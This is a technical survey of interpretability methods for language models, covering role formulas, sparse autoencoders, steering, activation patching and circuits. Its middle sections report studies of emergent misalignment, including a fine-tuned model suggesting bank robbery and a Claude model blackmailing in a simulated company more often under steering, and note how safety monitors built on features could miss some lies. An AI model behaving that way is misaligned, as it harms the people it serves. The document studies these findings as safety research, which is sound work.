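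Suppose the vector for "spy" is (2, 1), "poet" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, which would have a role of its own, "The spy helped the poet" gives the following:

| | spy ⊗ subject | poet ⊗ object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| Second row | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 |

If the spy and the poet swap roles, the rows of the sum become 3, −1 and 4, 2. The first column is still (3, 4), the sum of the two word vectors without roles, but the second column changes sign. Both words can be recovered from the original sum. The average of its columns is (2, 1), the subject "spy", and half their difference is (1, 3), the object "poet".

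McCoy and colleagues choose the roles by hand and fit everything else in the formula to the network's activations. They first tried this on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the networks worked almost as well when the formula's output replaced their own activations. When all letters had the same role, the formula failed. A scheme that defined a letter's role by its two neighbours also did worse, although it had 729 roles to fit instead of 21, so having many adjustable constants doesn't guarantee success.

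The largest test used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. The researchers replaced the activations at every layer for all the input except the prompt's fixed wording. The best formula was based on the assumption that each token's activation contains that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task. With this formula, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points from its normal level, which ranged from 76% on syllogisms to over 96% on four of the tasks.

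The researchers then edited individual parts of the structure. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's term for "polite" describing the object and added its term for "polite" describing the subject. The model usually responded as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Mean accuracy across 31 types of intervention was 0.903. Editing the activations of a single word was nearly enough to swap it for another. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited later tokens, so information about structure seems to be spread over many positions.

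None of this yet shows that the network multiplies words by roles, because it could have a separate, unrelated vector for each pair, such as "poet as object". To check, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without some of the pairs and then tested it on those pairs. If the vectors were unrelated, the formula could not predict the missing ones. For gpt-oss, it did substantially better than chance on five of the tasks, but not on arithmetic.

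### What the role formula leaves open

McCoy and colleagues state that a good fit doesn't identify a unique formula. If a network only counted positions from the left, a formula using positions from both ends would also fit, because the extra information can go unused. Several other proposed ways of encoding symbols in vectors are special cases of the same formula, and the method can't show which of them a network uses. The method also doesn't explain how the network produces these activations, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the network computes tensor products.

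The formula has an advantage, too, because the researchers give it the correct words and roles. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activation at the final full stop. For a middle layer of gpt-oss, this network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from real activations but 96% from the formula's output. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the formula is a cleaner version of a structure that the model implements only roughly. Some of the improvement could also come from the formula restoring words that the real activation had lost.

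All six gpt-oss tasks follow strict rules, and a short conventional program could solve each one. Ordinary language is less regular, and the researchers would have to guess many more roles. A search failed to find role binding in the J-space, the internal representations that a model is poised to put into words.

In a companion paper, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue more broadly that the role formula explains why four existing methods work: analogies between vectors, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching. They derive each method from the formula and report that versions built from a single fitted formula perform about as well as the standard ones. For example, a linear probe for the subject of a sentence does the same thing as the averaging that recovered "spy" from the grid.

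For analogies, they use short lists of numbers. Changing the list 2, 1, 7 to 2, 5, 7 should shift the activation by the same amount as changing 3, 1, 0 to 3, 5, 0, because the terms for the unchanged numbers cancel:

h(2, 5, 7) − h(2, 1, 7) = W((f₅ − f₁)⊗r₂) = h(3, 5, 0) − h(3, 1, 0)

The derivation is correct, but the terms would also cancel if "5 in second place" and "1 in second place" had unrelated vectors. Working analogies are therefore evidence that activations are sums, and the tests on missing pairs are much better evidence for the multiplication. The formula also fits language models less closely than the other networks Zhang and McCoy studied. For simple sentences, it explained over 90% of the variance in models built to represent whole sentences, but for language models they report only that it explained more than 60%.

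## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. If a model stores its features in superposition, the autoencoder should separate them. Researchers can use it without labels and without first guessing what the model stores, as they must when fitting a circle or a set of roles to activations.

### From an activation to a short list

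The autoencoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every direction on its list:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The vector eᵢ and the number cᵢ are learned constants, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The vectors dᵢ are the directions on the list, and b is another learned constant. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

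‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the total strength and so pushes most strengths to zero. Each strength counts in proportion to the length of its direction. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction.

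Suppose activations have only two numbers, b is zero, and the list contains three directions of length one:

- bridge: (1, 0)
- San Francisco: (0, 1)
- Golden Gate Bridge: (0.6, 0.8)

The activation (3, 4) equals 3 × bridge + 4 × San Francisco. It also equals 5 × Golden Gate Bridge. Both descriptions are exact, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single direction. These formulas for the strengths produce that result:

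bridge: ReLU(x₁ − (3/4)x₂)

San Francisco: ReLU(x₂ − (4/3)x₁)

Golden Gate Bridge: ReLU((5/3)x₁ + (5/4)x₂ − 5)

For (3, 4) the strengths are 0, 0 and 5. For (3, 0), an ordinary bridge, they are 3, 0 and 0.

The penalty also makes strengths slightly too low. Reducing the strength of 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but lowers the penalty by 0.005. Some later autoencoders avoid this by penalising the number of active features instead of their total strength.

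The autoencoder's loss does not depend on how the language model uses the activation. Later layers might use "bridge" and "San Francisco" separately, and the autoencoder would still combine them into one feature because one active feature gives a lower loss than two.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and found interpretable features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

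They trained three autoencoders with different numbers of features. In each one, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so as much as 35% may have been left unexplained. Many features in the larger autoencoders were also "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features on the list | Dead features | Features for San Francisco |
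|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 11 |

One feature in the largest autoencoder responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, this feature had the highest average activation every time. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

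To steer the model, the researchers fixed a feature's strength at a chosen value α. If the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in place, this amounts to

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was fixed at ten times its highest normal value. Because the value was so high, the experiment shows that the feature can influence the output, but not how much it does in an ordinary conversation.

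A feature for errors in code passed a more varied set of tests. It responded to a misspelled variable name in Python and to similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. It also responded to division by zero, so it was detecting more than odd spellings. When the researchers increased its activation on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set its activation far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

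Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to interpret. For a more typical sample, they drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random and had Claude 3 Opus label each one and predict its activations, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 XL. The predictions were significantly more accurate for the features. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3, so the autoencoder was not simply recovering single neurons.

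### Splitting, absorption and missing features

The growing number of San Francisco features is an example of feature splitting. With a longer list, the autoencoder can replace one broad feature with several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found that the narrower features have similar directions and related meanings. Splitting gives researchers more detail, but it also means the number of features depends on the length of the list as well as the contents of the model.

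Feature absorption is harder to notice. In the example with three directions, the "bridge" feature has a strength of zero when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, because the more specific direction already includes the "bridge" part. The penalty causes this because it is smaller when one feature is active than when two are. Someone who looked only at texts where the "bridge" feature was active would see only bridges and reasonably label it "bridge", without seeing that it misses the Golden Gate Bridge.

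A feature that misses some instances of its concept could be a serious problem in a safety monitor. For example, a feature might be active only when a model is lying, yet stay at zero for a common type of lie that has its own feature. To rule this out, researchers have to check how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues instead measured how often the concept is present when the feature is active, because they found the first test hard to do rigorously.

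Some concepts have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that were rare in the training data were the most likely to be missing. From this pattern, Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion features that aren't dead. A combination of other features may still represent a concept that lacks its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

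### Personas behind emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

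To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after the bad fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

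The most effective feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

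These results suggest how narrow training could have such broad effects. GPT-4o had probably learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Imitating a character who gives harmful advice makes the model more likely to produce the bad answers in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning strengthens the features for such characters. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model could start to do the same.

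Wang and colleagues chose the ten features partly by their effect on the same questions they used to report the results, which may exaggerate the effect. But the features worked across several fine-tuned models, and two later studies support the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. This order matters because a direction extracted from an already misaligned model might only describe the result of the fine-tuning. The paper also compares its interventions with random sets of directions of the same size.

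*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found features for deception, sarcasm and similar traits in four open models. Steering single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in normal models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models back to near their original rate. The researchers also searched a million web documents from an open training collection for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

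The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case for a monitor, because they already knew which behaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief.

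The misalignment was also easy to reverse. The model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time after further training on 120 examples of secure code, and 0.5% of the time after training on 120 examples of correct health advice instead. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had reduced the broader misalignment more than the habit of writing insecure code that caused it.

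### Vectors made by averaging

Researchers who already have a trait in mind can find a direction for it without an autoencoder. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the "persona vectors" of Chen and colleagues, which start from a plain-language description of a trait. The method averages activations that go with the trait and subtracts the average of those that go with its absence:

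v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

Adding a positive multiple of v to the residual stream strengthens the trait, and a negative multiple weakens it. Researchers can also monitor how far a model's activations extend along v, for example to detect unwanted changes in its character.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

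The resulting emotion vectors responded to more than emotional words. The researchers gave the model a message from a user who had taken a painkiller for back pain, and changed only the dose. Activations along these vectors changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. For example, "be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465 and "format data into tables and spreadsheets" scored 1,374. The researchers then steered the model with an emotion vector while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

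The vectors also affected how often the model blackmailed someone in a simulated company. Given the opportunity, it did so 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72% when researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector and suppressed the "calm" one. Steering the other way reduced it to 0%.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply subjective experience. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross consider even this term too strong. They argue that the neural pattern of a human emotion varies from one occasion to the next, and that the emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation. In their view, Claude has learned to represent what emotion words mean, and these representations influence its output in the same way as any other part of the context.

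Goldenberg and Gross make a good point about variation, since averaging 1,200 stories produces one vector per emotion however much the individual cases differ. Their claim that nothing in the model corresponds to a narrowing of attention is less convincing. The structure of the computation is fixed, as they say, but the attention weights depend on the activations, so steering could change which earlier tokens the model attends to. They present no measurements of this. Whichever term is better, the steering results show that the vectors affect what the model does.

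### Random networks and repeated runs

An autoencoder will produce a list of features for any network, even an untrained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual scores distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For each of 100 sampled features per autoencoder, a language model wrote a label and then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature.

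In many settings, the features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance in a control where each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the test wasn't simply too lenient. Trained and random networks were harder to tell apart when they were larger.

Sparse autoencoders can find features that are very easy to label even in a random network, because text already has a sparse structure. Any given word is rare, and a random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds only to "bridge". Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models most features still responded to only one or a few.

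A high average labelling score is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The results cast much less doubt on the best individual examples, because a feature that merely detects a token could not respond to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, or to bugs in three programming languages. The objection also doesn't apply to steering results, because a network with random weights has no sensible behaviour to steer.

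Training an autoencoder twice can also give two different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose report that autoencoders learn different features from the same data, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites their work as a reason not to treat any list as complete. The example with three directions shows how this could happen. If one run learns "bridge" and "San Francisco" and uses its third place for something else, it can still reconstruct (3, 4) exactly. Its penalty is higher for this activation but may be lower by as much for others. Either list could be useful, but there would be no good reason to treat either as the model's own set of basic units. If a conclusion depends on a feature, researchers should check that a second run also finds it.

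### Comparisons with simpler methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler ways to detect and steer concepts. They used two Gemma 2 models and the autoencoders Google had released for them. For each layer they tested, they took 500 concepts from existing labels of autoencoder features. They scored detection by the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall rating falls sharply if any of the three is poor.

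| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Training a small addition to the weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

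Much of the autoencoders' failure at detecting concepts came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That was hardly better than the score from counting words, and choosing features this way did not improve steering. A simpler method, which subtracts the model's average activation on text without the concept from its average on text with it, did better at both detection and steering and needed only 144 short examples per concept.

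Jørgensen and Hansen replied that better labels also improve steering. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". With features chosen this way, steering came close to the LoRA result in *AxBench*, though it remained below prompting. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they kept only the 50 best matches and used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher than it had in *AxBench*, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. Even so, well-labeled features steer much better than the original test indicated. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering a form of "controlled damage" and recommend it for research rather than for products.

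Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels account for part of the poor result. They also note that their supervised methods require researchers to know the concept in advance, and suggest that these methods and autoencoders can complement each other. That requirement matters less for a benchmark, which supplies the concepts, than for an investigation like OpenAI's. Someone studying models trained on insecure code could easily have averaged activations for "malicious" and "harmless" answers, but would have had little reason to try sarcasm. Six of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found relate to sarcasm, directly or loosely. They report that they made faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler methods.

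By late 2026, researchers had lost much of their optimism about sparse autoencoders but still used them. Barez and colleagues list dead and duplicate features, splitting, absorption and differences between training runs among the method's known problems. Some researchers have returned to analyzing neurons, and others use transcoders to study how features are connected. In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for features behind emergent misalignment, then used steering to test whether the features they found controlled it.

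## Circuits found by swapping and removing components

A sparse autoencoder can list the features in an activation, but it does not show which parts of the network produced them or use them later. To find those parts, researchers use activation patching, which means running a model on two nearly identical prompts and copying activations from one run into the other.

### Swapping one activation between two prompts

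Consider two prompts that differ in one name:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The first should continue with "Mary" and the second with "John". Let m be the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". A researcher records m for both prompts, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation copied from the clean run. The recovery is the share of the original difference that the copy restores:

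recovery = (patched m − corrupted m) / (clean m − corrupted m)

Suppose m is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one, and 1.5 after the researcher patches one attention head. The recovery is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means patching the head made no difference, and 1 means patching that head alone restored the clean result.

The choice of prompts limits which components the experiment can find. A head that detects that a name should come next does the same thing in both prompts, so its recovery is close to 0 even if the model needs it to do the task.

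### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in language models consists of two attention heads in different layers that together continue a text of the form "A B … A" with "B". Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed its development in 34 transformers.

In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, the name "Dursleys" ends with the tokens "urs" and "leys". At every position, the first head copies in information about the previous token, so the position of "leys" records that "urs" came before it. When "urs" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, finds the earlier position that came right after "urs" and raises the score of the token there, "leys". The circuit works on random tokens too, so it can't be a memorised table of common word pairs.

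Olsson and colleagues measured how much models gain from context by subtracting their loss on the 500th token of a text from their loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gain jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. A gain of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. Models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

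Something else could have caused both changes. For example, models may learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would make many other mechanisms possible. The researchers therefore altered the architecture so that a single layer could do what the two heads do. With this change, one-layer models made the jump, which they normally never do, and models with more layers made it earlier. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain from context.

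Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might also be responsible for most learning from context in large models. They called their evidence for this "preliminary and indirect" because it was mainly correlational.

### Learning a task from examples

Most people use "learning from context" to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is more specific than lower loss on later tokens. For example, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should continue with "Cairo". An induction head that only copies can't do this, because "Cairo" doesn't appear in the prompt.

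Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task. They identified the function-vector heads by averaging each head's output over many prompts for one task, patching that average into prompts with shuffled example answers, and checking whether the correct answer became more likely.

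They removed each kind of head from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. When they removed induction heads, they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa, because some heads do both jobs. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

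By Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger. So the disagreement between the two studies is mostly about what to measure. Induction heads also remain important for tasks that depend on repeated sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic task of this kind, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

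Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and they conjectured that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract skill. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by training a billion-parameter model without rewarding it for tokens it could predict by copying. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A model trained without reward on the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so the drop wasn't caused by having fewer tokens to learn from.

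At the end of training, the model that copied less averaged 19.5% on 34 tasks like the one about capitals, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the examples never included the correct answer, the model that copied less did better, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%. A model can therefore learn such tasks without a sudden jump in copying. But the model that copied less still had some weak induction heads, which may have helped.

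### Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scored the correct name above the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average lead of 3.56.

The researchers worked backwards from the output with a variant of activation patching called path patching. It changes a head's output only along the direct route to a chosen part of the network, and holds the other heads at their original values. They found 26 heads of seven types:

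| Type of head | Number | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", finds the first one and records its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", finds "went" and passes on similar information |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", uses this information to turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
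| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Helps supply the name if the name movers are missing |

Here the induction heads mainly help to locate the repeated name, which is not the job for which researchers named them.

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or from the position where it first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on other sentences. With the right position but a random name, the correct answer's lead fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the wrong position, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The heads therefore pass on both kinds of information, but position matters more.

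If the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating both names should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the mistakes.

### Heads that oppose the answer and heads that replace others

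Wang and colleagues did not expect to find heads that lower the score of the right answer. They speculate that these heads, the negative name movers, keep the model from being too confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

More surprisingly, when the researchers removed all three name movers, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%. Backup heads had begun to supply the name, and one of the negative name movers now raised the lead. The researchers suspect this self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

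Ablation can greatly understate a component's importance because of self-repair, or the hydra effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head adds 2 to a lead of 3.5. When a researcher removes it, other heads compensate by adding 1.8, so the lead falls by only 0.2, to 3.3. This drop measures how much the lead depends on the head when other heads can compensate. If the researcher instead holds all other heads at their normal values, the lead falls by the full 2, which is the head's normal contribution.

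A weak ablation result is hard to interpret. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from several small models. Three of the models became clearly worse at completing repeated sequences, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. The GPT-2 models may rely less on that head, or other heads may have compensated.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's lead. Because of the backup heads, they also used a stricter test. If the circuit is complete, removing some of its heads should affect the circuit and the whole model equally. This was roughly true for random sets of heads, but a targeted search found sets for which the two leads differed by as much as 3.09, so the 26 heads are not the full explanation. The study also left the MLPs largely unexplained,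 although the model could not do the task with all MLPs after the first layer removed.

### Patching a pathway the model does not use

Researchers often suspect that a feature takes up only one direction of a component's activation, so they patch only that direction. If v is a direction of length one, and p and p* are how far the original activation x and the other run's activation extend along it, the patched activation is

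x′ = x + (p* − p)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes the three values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always x, and the first value doesn't affect it.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 3 along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes the three values from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The first value never affects the output, and the second is always 0 in normal use. The patch uses the difference in the first value to make the second nonzero, which makes it look as if the network carries its input along v.

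Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They searched the layer 8 MLP for the direction that best made the model act as if the names were in the opposite order. Patching this direction reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%, even though patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. At least three-quarters of the dimensions of this MLP's neuron activations cannot affect its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. If the patch had worked through the model's normal pathway, removing a part with no effect on the output should have made little difference.

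The same search in the residual stream found a direction that reversed the model's preference on average, and further tests suggested that the model normally uses it. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject the method, but they recommend additional evidence that the model normally uses the direction found.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. Some of them had developed the search method. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that if the three values in their small example are described along different axes, the supposedly illusory direction becomes the one that carries the input. They argue that in GPT-2, such axes would have to mix activations from different components. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, a successful patch shows that a direction can control the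 answer but doesn't show that the model normally uses it that way.

### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make circuits easier to find. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

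For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else in the model fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well. The model still performed a task well when only that task's circuit was kept, and much worse when the circuit was removed.

One circuit, with nine connections, selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a piece of quoted text. One neuron in an early MLP responds to either kind of opening mark. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative activation for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

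A second circuit determines whether a list needs one or two closing brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets make up 20% of a ten-token text but only 5% of a forty-token one, so this explanation predicts that the model will fail to recognise long nested lists. The model did fail on them, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation because the researchers had not used these failures to find the circuit.

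Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for detailed study because the circuits looked simple, and parts of the more complex circuits still have several roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are interpretable on their own, far more than in dense models.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

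Gao and colleagues would like to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. Attribution graphs serve a similar purpose, using a more readable imitation of a model. In a preliminary test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model and maps that translate its activations into those of a dense four-layer model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

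## Attribution graphs of a commercial model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trained an imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku that is easier to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues then used the imitation to trace how Haiku arrives at its answers to particular prompts.

### An imitation of the MLPs

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what an MLP will add to the residual stream from the MLP's input, rather than reconstructing its own input.

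Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders because autoencoder features are hard to trace through an MLP. Such a feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its effect on the MLP's output depends on the rest of the input. A transcoder replaces the neurons with features that each add a fixed vector to the MLP's output, multiplied by the feature's strength.

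Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, the feature strengths aₖ and the predicted MLP output ŷₙ at layer n are

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₙ = D₁ₙa₁ + D₂ₙa₂ + … + Dₙₙaₙ

The matrices E and D are learned. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The training loss combines reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, like that of a sparse autoencoder, but covers all layers at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

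Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. In a smaller, 18-layer language model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong, as well as the easiest ones, which it answered with more than 80% confidence. Even so, 50% agreement is too low for the replacement to substitute for the original.

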